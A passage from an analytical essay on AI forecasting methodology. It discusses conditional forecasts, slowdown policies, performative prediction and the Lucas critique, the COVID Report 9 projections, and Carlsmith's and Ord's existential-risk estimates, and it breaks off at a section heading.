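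Disruptions probably account for little of the difference between the two forecasts. The forecast for tasks was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it was somewhere around 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for occupations. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to expect about a two-in-three chance of a disruption within 14 years bad enough to stop AI. Other differences in how the questions were asked seem more important. Respondents to the occupations question had just thought about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Even the format of the answer made a large difference. The 50% point for tasks was 34 years away when respondents gave the probability for a fixed year, but 17 years away when they gave the year for a fixed probability.

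Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, handled the problem better in 2023 by publishing both kinds of forecast. Barnett expected transformative AI within 15 years, assuming no coordinated delays, no substantial regulation, no war between great powers or other large catastrophe, no global depression, and no fundamental mistake about reality, such as living in a simulation. After allowing for regulation, other delays and errors in the model, Barnett's median was about 20 years away, with a tail extending many decades. The conditions on the first forecast are what the opening section calls a definite clause, and readers can check nearly all of them.

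Publishing both forecasts also lets other people check that they are consistent. Barnett initially gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, while an aggressive version of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave full automation a 28% chance. Barnett attributed much of the difference to regulation, war and other delays that Davidson's model leaves out. A critic replied that there was at least a 20% chance of no significant delay, which alone would put the unconditional probability at 0.28 × 0.20 or more, nearly 6%. Barnett agreed that 2% was too low and raised the forecast to 5%, then later to 18%.

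### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Few forecasters have assigned explicit probabilities to political events and disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and counted it only if companies had deployed it at scale by 2043. They then listed ten conditions that would all have to be met and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each row.

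| Requirement | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
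| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities in the last five rows multiply to 38%. They make little difference to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion, because the technical rows already reduce the probability to about 1%. They would matter much more to someone confident about the technology. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. If the 45% estimate didn't account for politics and disasters, these five rows would reduce it to 17%.

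Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worked out some of these numbers much more carefully than others. For war, they gathered forecasts about Taiwan, nuclear weapons and conflict between great powers. They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. For depression, they assumed a 10% chance of one and a 50% chance that it would cause enough delay. Their 70% chance that regulation doesn't derail AGI is a guess, supported by examples of technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and biological weapons. This ties regulation with war as the largest political risk in the table, although the estimate for regulation has far less evidence behind it.

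Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities below 1 almost guarantees a small answer. They cite Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by giving him a 50% chance at each of six stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than expected, so 50% was too low for the sixth. They say they avoided this mistake by making each estimate conditional on the earlier successes. For example, they assume that governments are much more likely to regulate, and rivals more likely to go to war, in a world where AGI is close.

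Critics also objected that the rows aren't separate conditions that must all be met. A war or a slow year for chip production delays AGI, but better algorithms can make up the time. If a forecast depends on the sum of five uncertain quantities, the sum can be above average without all five being above average. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated the chance of an event delaying AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of the event itself. This answers part of the objection, but whether a delay pushes AGI past the deadline depends on when it would otherwise have arrived. Suppose that, without a delay, half of the futures that reach AGI by 2043 do so in 2030 and half in 2041, and that there is a 30% chance of a five-year delay. The 2030 futures would still meet the deadline, but 30% of the 2041 futures would miss it, so the probability of AGI by 2043 falls by 15% rather than 30%.

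They also recognise this dependence. They expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come in the last few years before then, and suggested much lower risks of derailment for anyone who expects it within five or ten years. A 40% chance of severe war over 20 years is about 2.5% a year if the risk is constant. Leaving war out therefore makes little difference to a forecast of a milestone in 2027, but too much to ignore in a forecast for 2043. The same is true of regulation, unless governments act because the milestone is approaching.

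### Whether to leave policy out

The AI Futures Project leaves slowdowns out because it considers a full-speed forecast more informative than an attempt to weigh every possible level of slowdown. That seems right for policymakers. A minister who asks when AI will be able to do all AI research wants to know how much time there is to act. If the forecaster has already assumed that ministers will probably act, the date comes out later and the problem looks less urgent than it is. Also, when two forecasters both assume full speed and publish different dates, readers can tell that they disagree about the technology and not about what the US Congress will do.

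A less convincing reason for leaving politics out is that it is hard to predict, so a guess about legislation could spoil a forecast that is otherwise based on data. But Lifland adjusts his dates for unknown errors in the model, which are at least as hard to estimate as the chance of a law. Leaving slowdowns out also doesn't avoid the guess, because anyone who takes the date at face value is in effect giving slowdowns a probability of zero.

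On the other hand, if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no regulation will have omitted the largest factor, however good its figures for chips and algorithms were. Cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers all spread with relatively little regulation, but governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning. AI's dependence on a small number of very expensive chip factories makes it easier to restrict. Governments also showed in 2020 that they can impose sweeping rules within weeks if a threat frightens them enough.

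However, companies and countries have strong incentives to be first, and the public may not become alarmed until very late. The effect of competition is easy to overstate, though. Bertrand Russell thought that only a world government could stop nations from developing and using nuclear weapons, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

One reader suggested to Barnett that a forecast should leave out regulation so that it could be used to argue for regulation. Barnett replied that the aim was to predict the future, not to argue for anything. Someone choosing a career or a pension can't influence whether governments slow AI down, so they need a forecast that includes that possibility. An official who has some influence also needs to know what would happen without a slowdown, but a forecast that assumes no slowdown can mislead people who use it for personal planning.

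### Observed and imposed conditions

A forecast that supposes nobody slows AI down can differ from a forecast for the futures in which no slowdown happened, as the example of 100 futures in the opening section showed. The first removes slowdowns from all the futures, while the second covers only those in which nobody chose to intervene, perhaps because AI looked less alarming.

In that example, every slowdown fell in a fast future. For a less extreme case, take 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them AI is alarming, with fast progress and frequent accidents, and in the other 50 it is calmer and slower. If nobody intervenes, AI has an 80% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 in the alarming futures and a 40% chance in the calm ones. Governments impose a slowdown in 60% of the alarming futures and 10% of the calm ones, with the slowdowns falling at random within each group.

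| | Alarming futures | Calm futures | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would reach the milestone if nobody intervened | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Have no slowdown | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Have no slowdown and reach the milestone | 16 | 18 | 34 |

The forecast is 60% (60 out of 100) with the condition imposed and 52% (34 out of 65) with it observed. The two differ, without any mistake about AI or politics, because observing the condition gives more weight to the calm futures, which make up half of the original futures but more than two-thirds of those without a slowdown.

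The observed forecast can also be higher than the imposed one. Legislation takes time, so a law may only arrive soon enough to matter if progress is slow. If we swap the chances, so that governments intervene in 10% of the fast futures and 60% of the slow ones, 44 of the 65 futures without a slowdown reach the milestone, and the observed forecast is 68%. To know which forecast is higher, a forecaster needs a view about why slowdowns happen, not just how likely they are.

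This matters most when somebody tries to turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. In the table, the chance that AI reaches the milestone with no slowdown is 34%. There are two correct ways to calculate it:

0.52 × 0.65 = 0.34

0.60 × 0.57 = 0.34

The first line multiplies the observed forecast by the overall chance of no slowdown, 65%. The second multiplies the imposed forecast by 57%, the chance of no slowdown among the 60 futures that would otherwise reach the milestone (34 out of 60). A reader who multiplies the imposed forecast of 60% by the overall 65% gets 39%, which is too high. The mistake is easy to make because the imposed forecast usually comes from a model, while the overall chance of a slowdown comes from a survey or a betting market on legislation.

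Allyn-Feuer and Sanders correctly use a conditional probability for regulation, a 70% chance that it doesn't derail progress given that the technology is on course. The AI Futures Project's August wording describes an imposed condition, which rules out a slowdown by assumption. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" could mean that or an observed condition, which is met if no slowdown happens. Lifland and colleagues almost certainly intend the imposed version, since their model has no governments in it. But in practice we can only observe whether a slowdown happens, and if 2027 ends without one, that will be some evidence about how alarming AI looked that year.

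### What slowdown policies would do to the dates

A full-speed forecast is more useful if the same model can also estimate a policy's effects. The AI Futures Model gained some ability to do this in August. In the older version, software improvements took effect immediately. The new version simulates the training run a company needs before an improvement shows up in its best AI, so a rule that takes computing power away from development also slows this step. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower even without a policy.

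The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) applies the model to two possible rules for American companies. Under the first, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The group models the rule as starting at Automated Coder and assumes that the safety research has side benefits for capabilities worth another 5%. The rule requires publication because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research. If a company used its safety share to improve its products, it would fund the work itself and have to give its competitors the results.

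The earlier equations give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a company would otherwise spend half of its computing power on capabilities, so that the cap cuts this fivefold, from 50% to an effective 10%. If its total computing power grows 3.8-fold a year, the amount left for capabilities returns to its old level after ln 5 / ln 3.8, or 1.2 years. Because the cap is a fixed percentage of a rapidly growing total, even a permanent cap delays later milestones by only up to 1.2 years under Whitfill and colleagues' compute-only rule, after which progress is as fast as before.

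The delay is longer once AI does the research. AI researchers and their experiments run on the same chips, so the rule cuts both fivefold. Because both inputs fall by the same factor, research effort also falls fivefold, whatever the value of σ. Algorithmic progress slows by a factor of 5^λ, which is about three if λ is 0.7. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a takeoff that would have had three stages of 12, 6 and 3 months instead has stages of 36, 18 and 9 months. Of the 42 months added, 24 come in the first stage, when AI is least capable.

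The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern in its own model and considers it a serious weakness of the rule. The project would prefer to gain time late in takeoff, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

The second rule would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Its effect depends on how much AI improves in nine months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the speed-up would be 20-fold at Automated Coder. The table uses these estimates to show how much speed engineers would lose when the rule took effect. For comparison, the last row assumes slower progress.

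| When the rule starts | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up with the newest AI | Speed-up with nine-month-old AI | Engineers slow down by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 5 months | 2× | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| Automated Coder | 5 months | 20× | 6.5× | 3.1× |
| Automated Coder | 10 months | 20× | 11× | 1.8× |

The age limit slows progress only slightly while AI helps little with research, and much more once AI does most of the research. It also has a larger effect when progress is fast. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's modelling, in which the age limit allows faster progress than the first rule at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The group sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to affect them very little. A reader commenting on the group's blog raised the problem of deciding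 when training ends. If companies keep updating a model after release, they could argue about its age indefinitely.

### How long a slowdown could last

Competition limits these delays more than the equations do. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks that much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so China would also slow down if the United States stopped. It estimates that China would then need about a year to catch up. American rules alone could therefore cause a delay of about a year at most, unless China also chose to regulate. A delay under an international agreement could last years and possibly decades.

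The date the rules take effect determines which forecast they change. Rules that begin today mostly delay Automated Coder, while rules that begin at Automated Coder leave that date unchanged and lengthen the takeoff afterwards. Summarising a policy as "a one-year delay" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster says which milestone it delays.

A temporary pause may also delay later milestones by less than its own length. Suppose companies stop all capabilities work for a year but keep building data centres. When they resume, they have as many chips as they would have had anyway, and only their algorithms are a year behind. In the compute-only model, algorithms account for almost half of the growth in effective compute, so the companies restart about six months behind the old trend. They then gradually catch up, because they have plenty of chips for experiments and have not yet used up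 the easier ideas. The pause therefore considerably delays a milestone due near its end but hardly delays one due five years later.

The AI Futures Project calls computing power left unused during a pause "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Adding the length of a pause to a forecast date is therefore wrong unless the pause also covers the construction of new computing power. Doing so could also mislead governments about how long they would have after the pause ended.

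*AI 2040* (2026) describes the longest slowdown that the AI Futures Project has worked out in detail, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan lets AI reach roughly the level of top human experts before the main pause, so it delays superintelligence far more than it delays Automated Coder.

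Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. A ten-year delay with that probability moves the average date of superintelligence back by six months to two years, but barely moves the median, since at least 80% of futures contain no such delay. A forecaster could therefore take the possibility of a treaty seriously and still publish almost the same median as someone who ignored it. The difference would appear in the late tail, which headlines rarely report. The plan has a larger effect on the probability of superintelligence by 2035. If that probability is 80% at full speed, and the chance of the plan is 20% regardless of how fast AI is progressing, the unconditional probability is 64%.

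### Slowdown measures in late 2026

Most measures under discussion in late 2026 would not slow AI developers down yet. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but not asking for the slowdown itself. At state level, commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog point to California's SB 53, which requires companies to summarise catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI every quarter, and to New York's RAISE Act, which puts oversight of frontier AI inside the state's financial regulator. These laws mostly give governments more information about what companies are doing. Export controls and local limits on data centres do restrict computing power, but mainly to hold back one country or to protect residents.

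The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A commenter disagreed, arguing that no federal statute mentions training runs, limits on capability or how companies divide their computing power. The president could try to stretch an emergency law, but the courts might well block that. A new statute would have to pass both houses of Congress, and an agency would then need 12 to 24 months to write the detailed rules. The commenter estimated that the whole process would take four to six years, so the first enforceable rule would arrive in 2030 at the earliest. The project's own median dates for Automated Coder at the time ranged from 2027 to 2030.

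Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both descriptions of American lawmaking are accurate. Together they suggest that ordinary legislation would probably come too late to affect a forecast for 2027 or 2028, and that a slowdown before then would most likely follow a frightening incident. This makes an early slowdown more probable in the futures where AI is advancing fastest.

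## Forecasts that change what they assume

Publishing a forecast can change the event it describes, which social scientists call reflexivity. A frightening AI forecast could lead governments to slow AI down, as a frightening incident could, and a forecast that excites investors could speed it up. This is a problem for AI forecasting because forecasts are most likely to affect investment, regulation and safety work, which modellers usually hold fixed.

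In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the subject from his argument onward. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it more likely to come true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, shows it prominently and so gets the click. It is self-defeating if publishing it makes it less likely to come true, as when a traffic service reports an empty road and drivers fill it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic, because a forecaster can often find a number that is still right after everyone has read it.

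### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p*, and the true probability is *f*(*p*) once people have reacted. The forecast is consistent only if

*f*(*p*) = *p*.

Take a warning first. An AI catastrophe has a 40% chance if nobody expects one, and each percentage point of published risk prompts enough safety work to remove half a point. Then *f*(*p*) = 0.40 − 0.5*p*. Now take a forecast that attracts investment. An AI milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if investors expect nothing, and each published point brings in enough money to add half a point, so *f*(*p*) = 0.20 + 0.5*p*. (The numbers are invented.)

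| Published probability | True risk of catastrophe afterwards | True chance of the milestone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 50% |

A modeller who holds safety work fixed forecasts a 40% risk, but publishing that forecast prompts safety work that cuts the risk to 20%. A forecast of 26.7% would remain correct after publication. Similarly, a modeller who holds investment fixed forecasts a 20% chance of reaching the milestone, but publishing that forecast attracts investment that raises the chance to 30%. Publishing 30% raises it to 35%, and further corrections converge on 40%.

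For any straight-line response *f*(*p*) = *a* + *bp*, with *b* below 1, the consistent forecast is *a* / (1 − *b*). This is double the model's figure, *a*, when *b* is 0.5, and a third lower when *b* is −0.5. Investment therefore shifts the forecast more than an equally strong cautious response does. A forecast that AI will arrive soon may well both attract money and alarm regulators, in which case even the sign of *b* is unclear.

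The effect of publishing also depends on what readers believed beforehand. If investors already gave the milestone a 40% chance, its true probability was 40% before the forecast, and publishing 40% changes nothing. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the effect of publishing with an equation in which the true probability moves towards the published figure.

At least one consistent forecast exists if the true probability responds to the published one without sudden jumps. On a square with the published probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two probabilities are equal. The curve showing how the true probability responds runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

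There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that there is only one if moving the published figure by a point always moves the true figure by clearly less than a point. They also give an example with three, in which savers read a forecast of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their money:

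*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% gives a true probability equal to the forecast. Publishing 50% gives 47.6%, and publishing 70% gives 71.8%. A forecaster who starts below 60% and keeps changing the forecast to match the resulting probability ends up at 10%, and one who starts above 60% ends up at 90%. AI investment could work the same way if a forecast of early arrival attracts the money needed for it and a forecast of late arrival drives that money away. Both forecasts would then be accurate, so the forecaster couldn't use accuracy to choose between them.

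Rewarding accuracy can make forecasters less honest. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. In the milestone example, someone who publishes the consistent 40% expects a score of 0.24. Someone who publishes 0% discourages investors, which lowers the true chance to 20% and the expected score to 0.20. The dishonest forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule of this type sometimes rewards dishonest forecasts in this way, and errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations.

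### When no single number is right

If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. Suppose a government imposes strict rules on AI whenever the published risk is above 25%, and the true risk is 10% with the rules and 40% without them. Publishing 25% or less makes the risk 40%, and publishing anything higher makes it 10%, so no published figure can be correct.

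Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a conditional forecast can solve this "prophet's dilemma". The forecaster publishes both figures, 40% without the rules and 10% with them, and both stay correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition it names. If publishing the 40% figure also makes companies voluntarily more careful, that figure is wrong again.

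Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can also handle sudden responses by choosing among forecasts at random. In the example, a forecaster could publish 25% half the time and slightly more the other half, and the average risk would also be 25%. That could suit a hospital that makes thousands of predictions, but it doesn't help with the arrival of AGI, which happens once.

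### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem with the models that governments used to choose policies. Economists wrote such models in the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy and other outside influences, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of constants estimated from past data. To test a policy, economists changed *x* and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ summarises how people and companies behave, and that their behaviour depends on the policies they expect. A new policy therefore changes θ too.

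One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The best existing estimates treated every tax change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants companies to see the credit as temporary, so that they hurry to use it. Lucas considered a credit that was on for an average of one year and then off for an average of five. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted, or somewhat less if companies adjusted slowly.

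He made the same argument about the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Sellers who see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are going up, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. If a government keeps inflation high permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra production disappears. A model that fit decades of data well could therefore still mispredict the effects of this policy.

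Lucas accepted that these models were good at short-term forecasting, where his criticism only occasionally mattered, but it mattered a great deal for comparing policies. The same is probably true of AI models. A time-horizon trend may predict next year's systems well and still be a poor guide to the effect of a limit on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimated their constants from years when no government limited how much computing power a company could use for research. Under a limit, companies would have a stronger reason to look for algorithms that save computation. If governments announced the limit in advance, companies would also have a reason to train as much as they could before it began. The earlier estimate that a fivefold cut in computing power for capabilities research would set that research back by at most 1.2 years leaves out both reactions.

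The Lucas critique is easy to overuse. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that Lucas's followers used a valid warning to attack other people's models while wrongly treating their own as exempt. It is more sensible to ask which of a model's constants depend on policy than to discard the model.

### Britain's half a million deaths

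The best-known recent projection that held behaviour fixed comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, compared how different policies would affect the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The table gives the results for Great Britain, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others.

| Response | Projected deaths |
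|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best "mitigation" policy: isolate cases, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart from others | About 250,000 |
| "Suppression": distancing for everyone, combined with other measures and repeated as needed over two years | 8,700–98,000 |

The first row was a baseline for judging the policies. Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any response "unlikely" and expected people to change their behaviour even without government orders. The other rows held behaviour fixed less obviously, by assuming constant rates of compliance, such as half of households always obeying a quarantine. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, objects that real people resist, learn and grow weary.

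There is good evidence that the projections affected policy. The British government had been planning something close to mitigation but announced much stricter measures after seeing the results. According to Malaysiakini, people involved in the decision said the study had helped change the government's position. A full lockdown followed on 23 March. Ferguson later told the New Statesman that 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen" and that the 250,000 figure was what changed policy.

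Many people quickly misread the projections. Later in March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000, and social media users took this as an admission that the first figure had been absurd. He explained in a statement, reprinted by ForexLive (2020), that the lower figure assumed the measures then in force and that his estimate without them had not changed. The National Review pointed out that the original report already included scenarios with fewer than 20,000 deaths. A journal article, *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, wrongly dated the 510,000 deaths to mid-April. Ferguson and colleagues had written that hospitals could run out of critical-care beds by then, with daily deaths peaking after about three months.

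*What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* raises the more serious objection that once governments had acted on the projections, nobody could check what would have happened otherwise. It also says that modellers typically hadn't projected what would happen with the policies in place. The first point is true of the projection of 510,000 deaths, but the second is unfair to Ferguson and colleagues, whose suppression scenarios did include the policies. Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths could also be tested, and it proved too low, as Britain passed that number before the end of April.

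### Evidence that AI forecasts change decisions

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic AI forecasts bring in funding and talent and signal regulatory urgency, which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. These effects are plausible, but they cite no evidence for them. They also list regulatory urgency among the things that may speed AI up, which is odd because worried regulators seem more likely to slow it down.

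According to the same review, decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. If officials ignore forecasts while investors and engineers act on them, the forecasts will be self-fulfilling overall.

Moore's Law is a documented example. It began as an observation about computer chips, and the industry then adopted it as a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. An AI forecast that extrapolates the long fall in the price of computation therefore relies partly on an older forecast that the chip industry worked to make true.

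The AI 2027 scenario offers evidence that AI forecasts can attract attention. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the response was larger than expected, at about the 90th percentile of the range Lifland had thought possible. Lifland also thinks the scenario led many readers to take short timelines more seriously and some to enter AI safety. This is one author's impression of the effects on beliefs and careers, and it doesn't cover laws or budgets.

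The evidence for Report 9 is stronger because it includes a dated policy change and statements from people involved in it. A forecast quoted in an investor's pitch or an open letter is weaker evidence, because people who have already made up their minds also look for numbers to quote.

### Forecasts offered as warnings

A forecaster can reply that a warning doesn't need to predict how people will respond to it. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that an epidemic model can succeed by changing the course of the epidemic, even if this makes its predictions less accurate. This seems right, but only if the forecaster makes clear that the figure is a warning, by writing "would, if nobody responds" instead of "will" in the same sentence as the number. A second figure for what happens if people do respond also helps,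 because it gives readers something to test. A forecaster who excuses a failed warning because people listened can't also present the same figure as an unconditional prediction.

Report 9 came close to meeting this standard. The sentence containing the 510,000 figure specifies "an unmitigated epidemic", but the word "unlikely" comes several sentences earlier. Anyone who quoted only the sentence with the figure left out that Ferguson and colleagues didn't expect the epidemic to go unmitigated.

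AI 2027 had its date in the title, and Lifland says that many readers fixed on that year. 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication his median had moved later, although the team still thought 2027 was close to the most likely single year. Labels don't always prevent misreadings. When the group published a later model with Lifland's settings as the default, journalists attributed the results to Kokotajlo, even though Lifland's name was next to the graphs.

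The group's latest forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which covers only one way the forecast could affect its own outcome. If it frightens governments into slowing AI development substantially, the condition fails and the forecast isn't wrong. But if a published date of 2027 attracts more money and researchers, the forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and the condition doesn't exclude this. To separate their forecast from its own influence, Lifland and colleagues would also have to state how much investment they assume. For example, they could give one date for the spending companies have already planned and another for twice as much.

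## Catastrophe probabilities and the response they assume

A risk estimate depends on everything a timeline depends on, and also on how people react to the danger. Governments may pass laws, companies may spend more on safety, and customers may abandon a product after an accident. Some forecasters include the reaction they expect, others assume there won't be one, and many don't say which they did. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore publish risk estimates that differ by a factor of two or more.

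### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's (2021) Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out every step of an estimate of how likely it is that, by 2070, people will permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

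Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities together.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
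| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds this to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Optimistic values for all six premises give about 1%, and pessimistic ones about 40%. A shorter version with three premises also gives about 5%, but Carlsmith had already settled on the longer version's figures, so the agreement is a weak check on the estimate.

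In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. A higher probability for the first premise could hardly explain the change by itself, because even a 100% chance that the systems will be affordable by 2070 would raise the product only to 7.9%. Carlsmith probably also became more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps.

The first premise is a timeline, and Carlsmith spends little time on it. The 65% estimate draws on expert opinion and on Open Philanthropy's research, including Cotra's Bio Anchors, which gave transformative AI a better than 65% chance by 2070. The risk estimate therefore depends partly on Cotra's assumptions, including a rate of algorithmic progress that proved far too slow. The premise's wording also resembles Cotra's. A treaty banning such systems could leave them "possible and financially feasible",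 so the treaty's effect would have to appear in a later premise.

Carlsmith invites readers with other timelines to substitute their own probability for the first premise. Someone who now puts it at 95% gets a total of 7.5%, but only if the later probabilities stay the same. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise partly reflects the thought that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems want. A reader who expects the systems in 2028 has to reconsider that 40%, because that date leaves only a small fraction of the 50 years for such progress.

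### Where Carlsmith includes a response

Carlsmith's probabilities account for people responding to the danger. Regulation, legal liability and public anger make a risky system less attractive to use, which lowers the probability of the third premise. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, the world might act in time to make the fifth premise false. Carlsmith imagines product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to bans that would otherwise be out of the question. Accidents at nuclear power stations had a similar effect on nuclear power in the United States.

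If the fourth and fifth premises were certain, the product would be 20%, about four times Carlsmith's estimate. The response he expects at those two steps therefore lowers the estimate by at most roughly a factor of four, since the premises can also fail for reasons unrelated to any response, such as AI systems being too limited to do much damage.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause. These figures allow for people starting to take the risks very seriously. The total would roughly double, to about one in three, under "business as usual", with concern and resources staying at today's levels, but Ord thinks an estimate based on that assumption would mislead readers.

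Ord's one in ten estimate also depends on a timeline, a roughly one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task arrives within the century. If nearly all the danger comes from those futures, the risk given such AI is about one in five. A reader now certain that such AI will arrive this century would therefore double Ord's estimate. Ord's allowance for society's response halves the total risk. If it also halves the AI risk, the two adjustments are about the same size.

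Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds even this surprisingly precise, and points out that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" exactly, so it is unclear whether the term includes an AI that faithfully obeys a malicious owner. The factor of two for society's response is small compared with these uncertainties, but removing the expected response can only raise the estimate, whereas Ord's general uncertainty could move it either way. A reader who mistakes the one in ten for a business-as-usual figure, and then lowers it because they expect governments to react, counts the reaction twice.

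The same double counting can happen when news arrives. In a later piece on how the risks have changed, Ord gives two reasons why the danger from climate change has fallen. People lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would have been, and scientists found evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than they had feared, so part of the risk had never been there. Similarly, a forecaster who already expected governments to pass certain AI laws should lower their estimate only a little when those laws pass, but a lot if researchers discover that AI is easier to control than anyone thought.

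### Figures with no stated response

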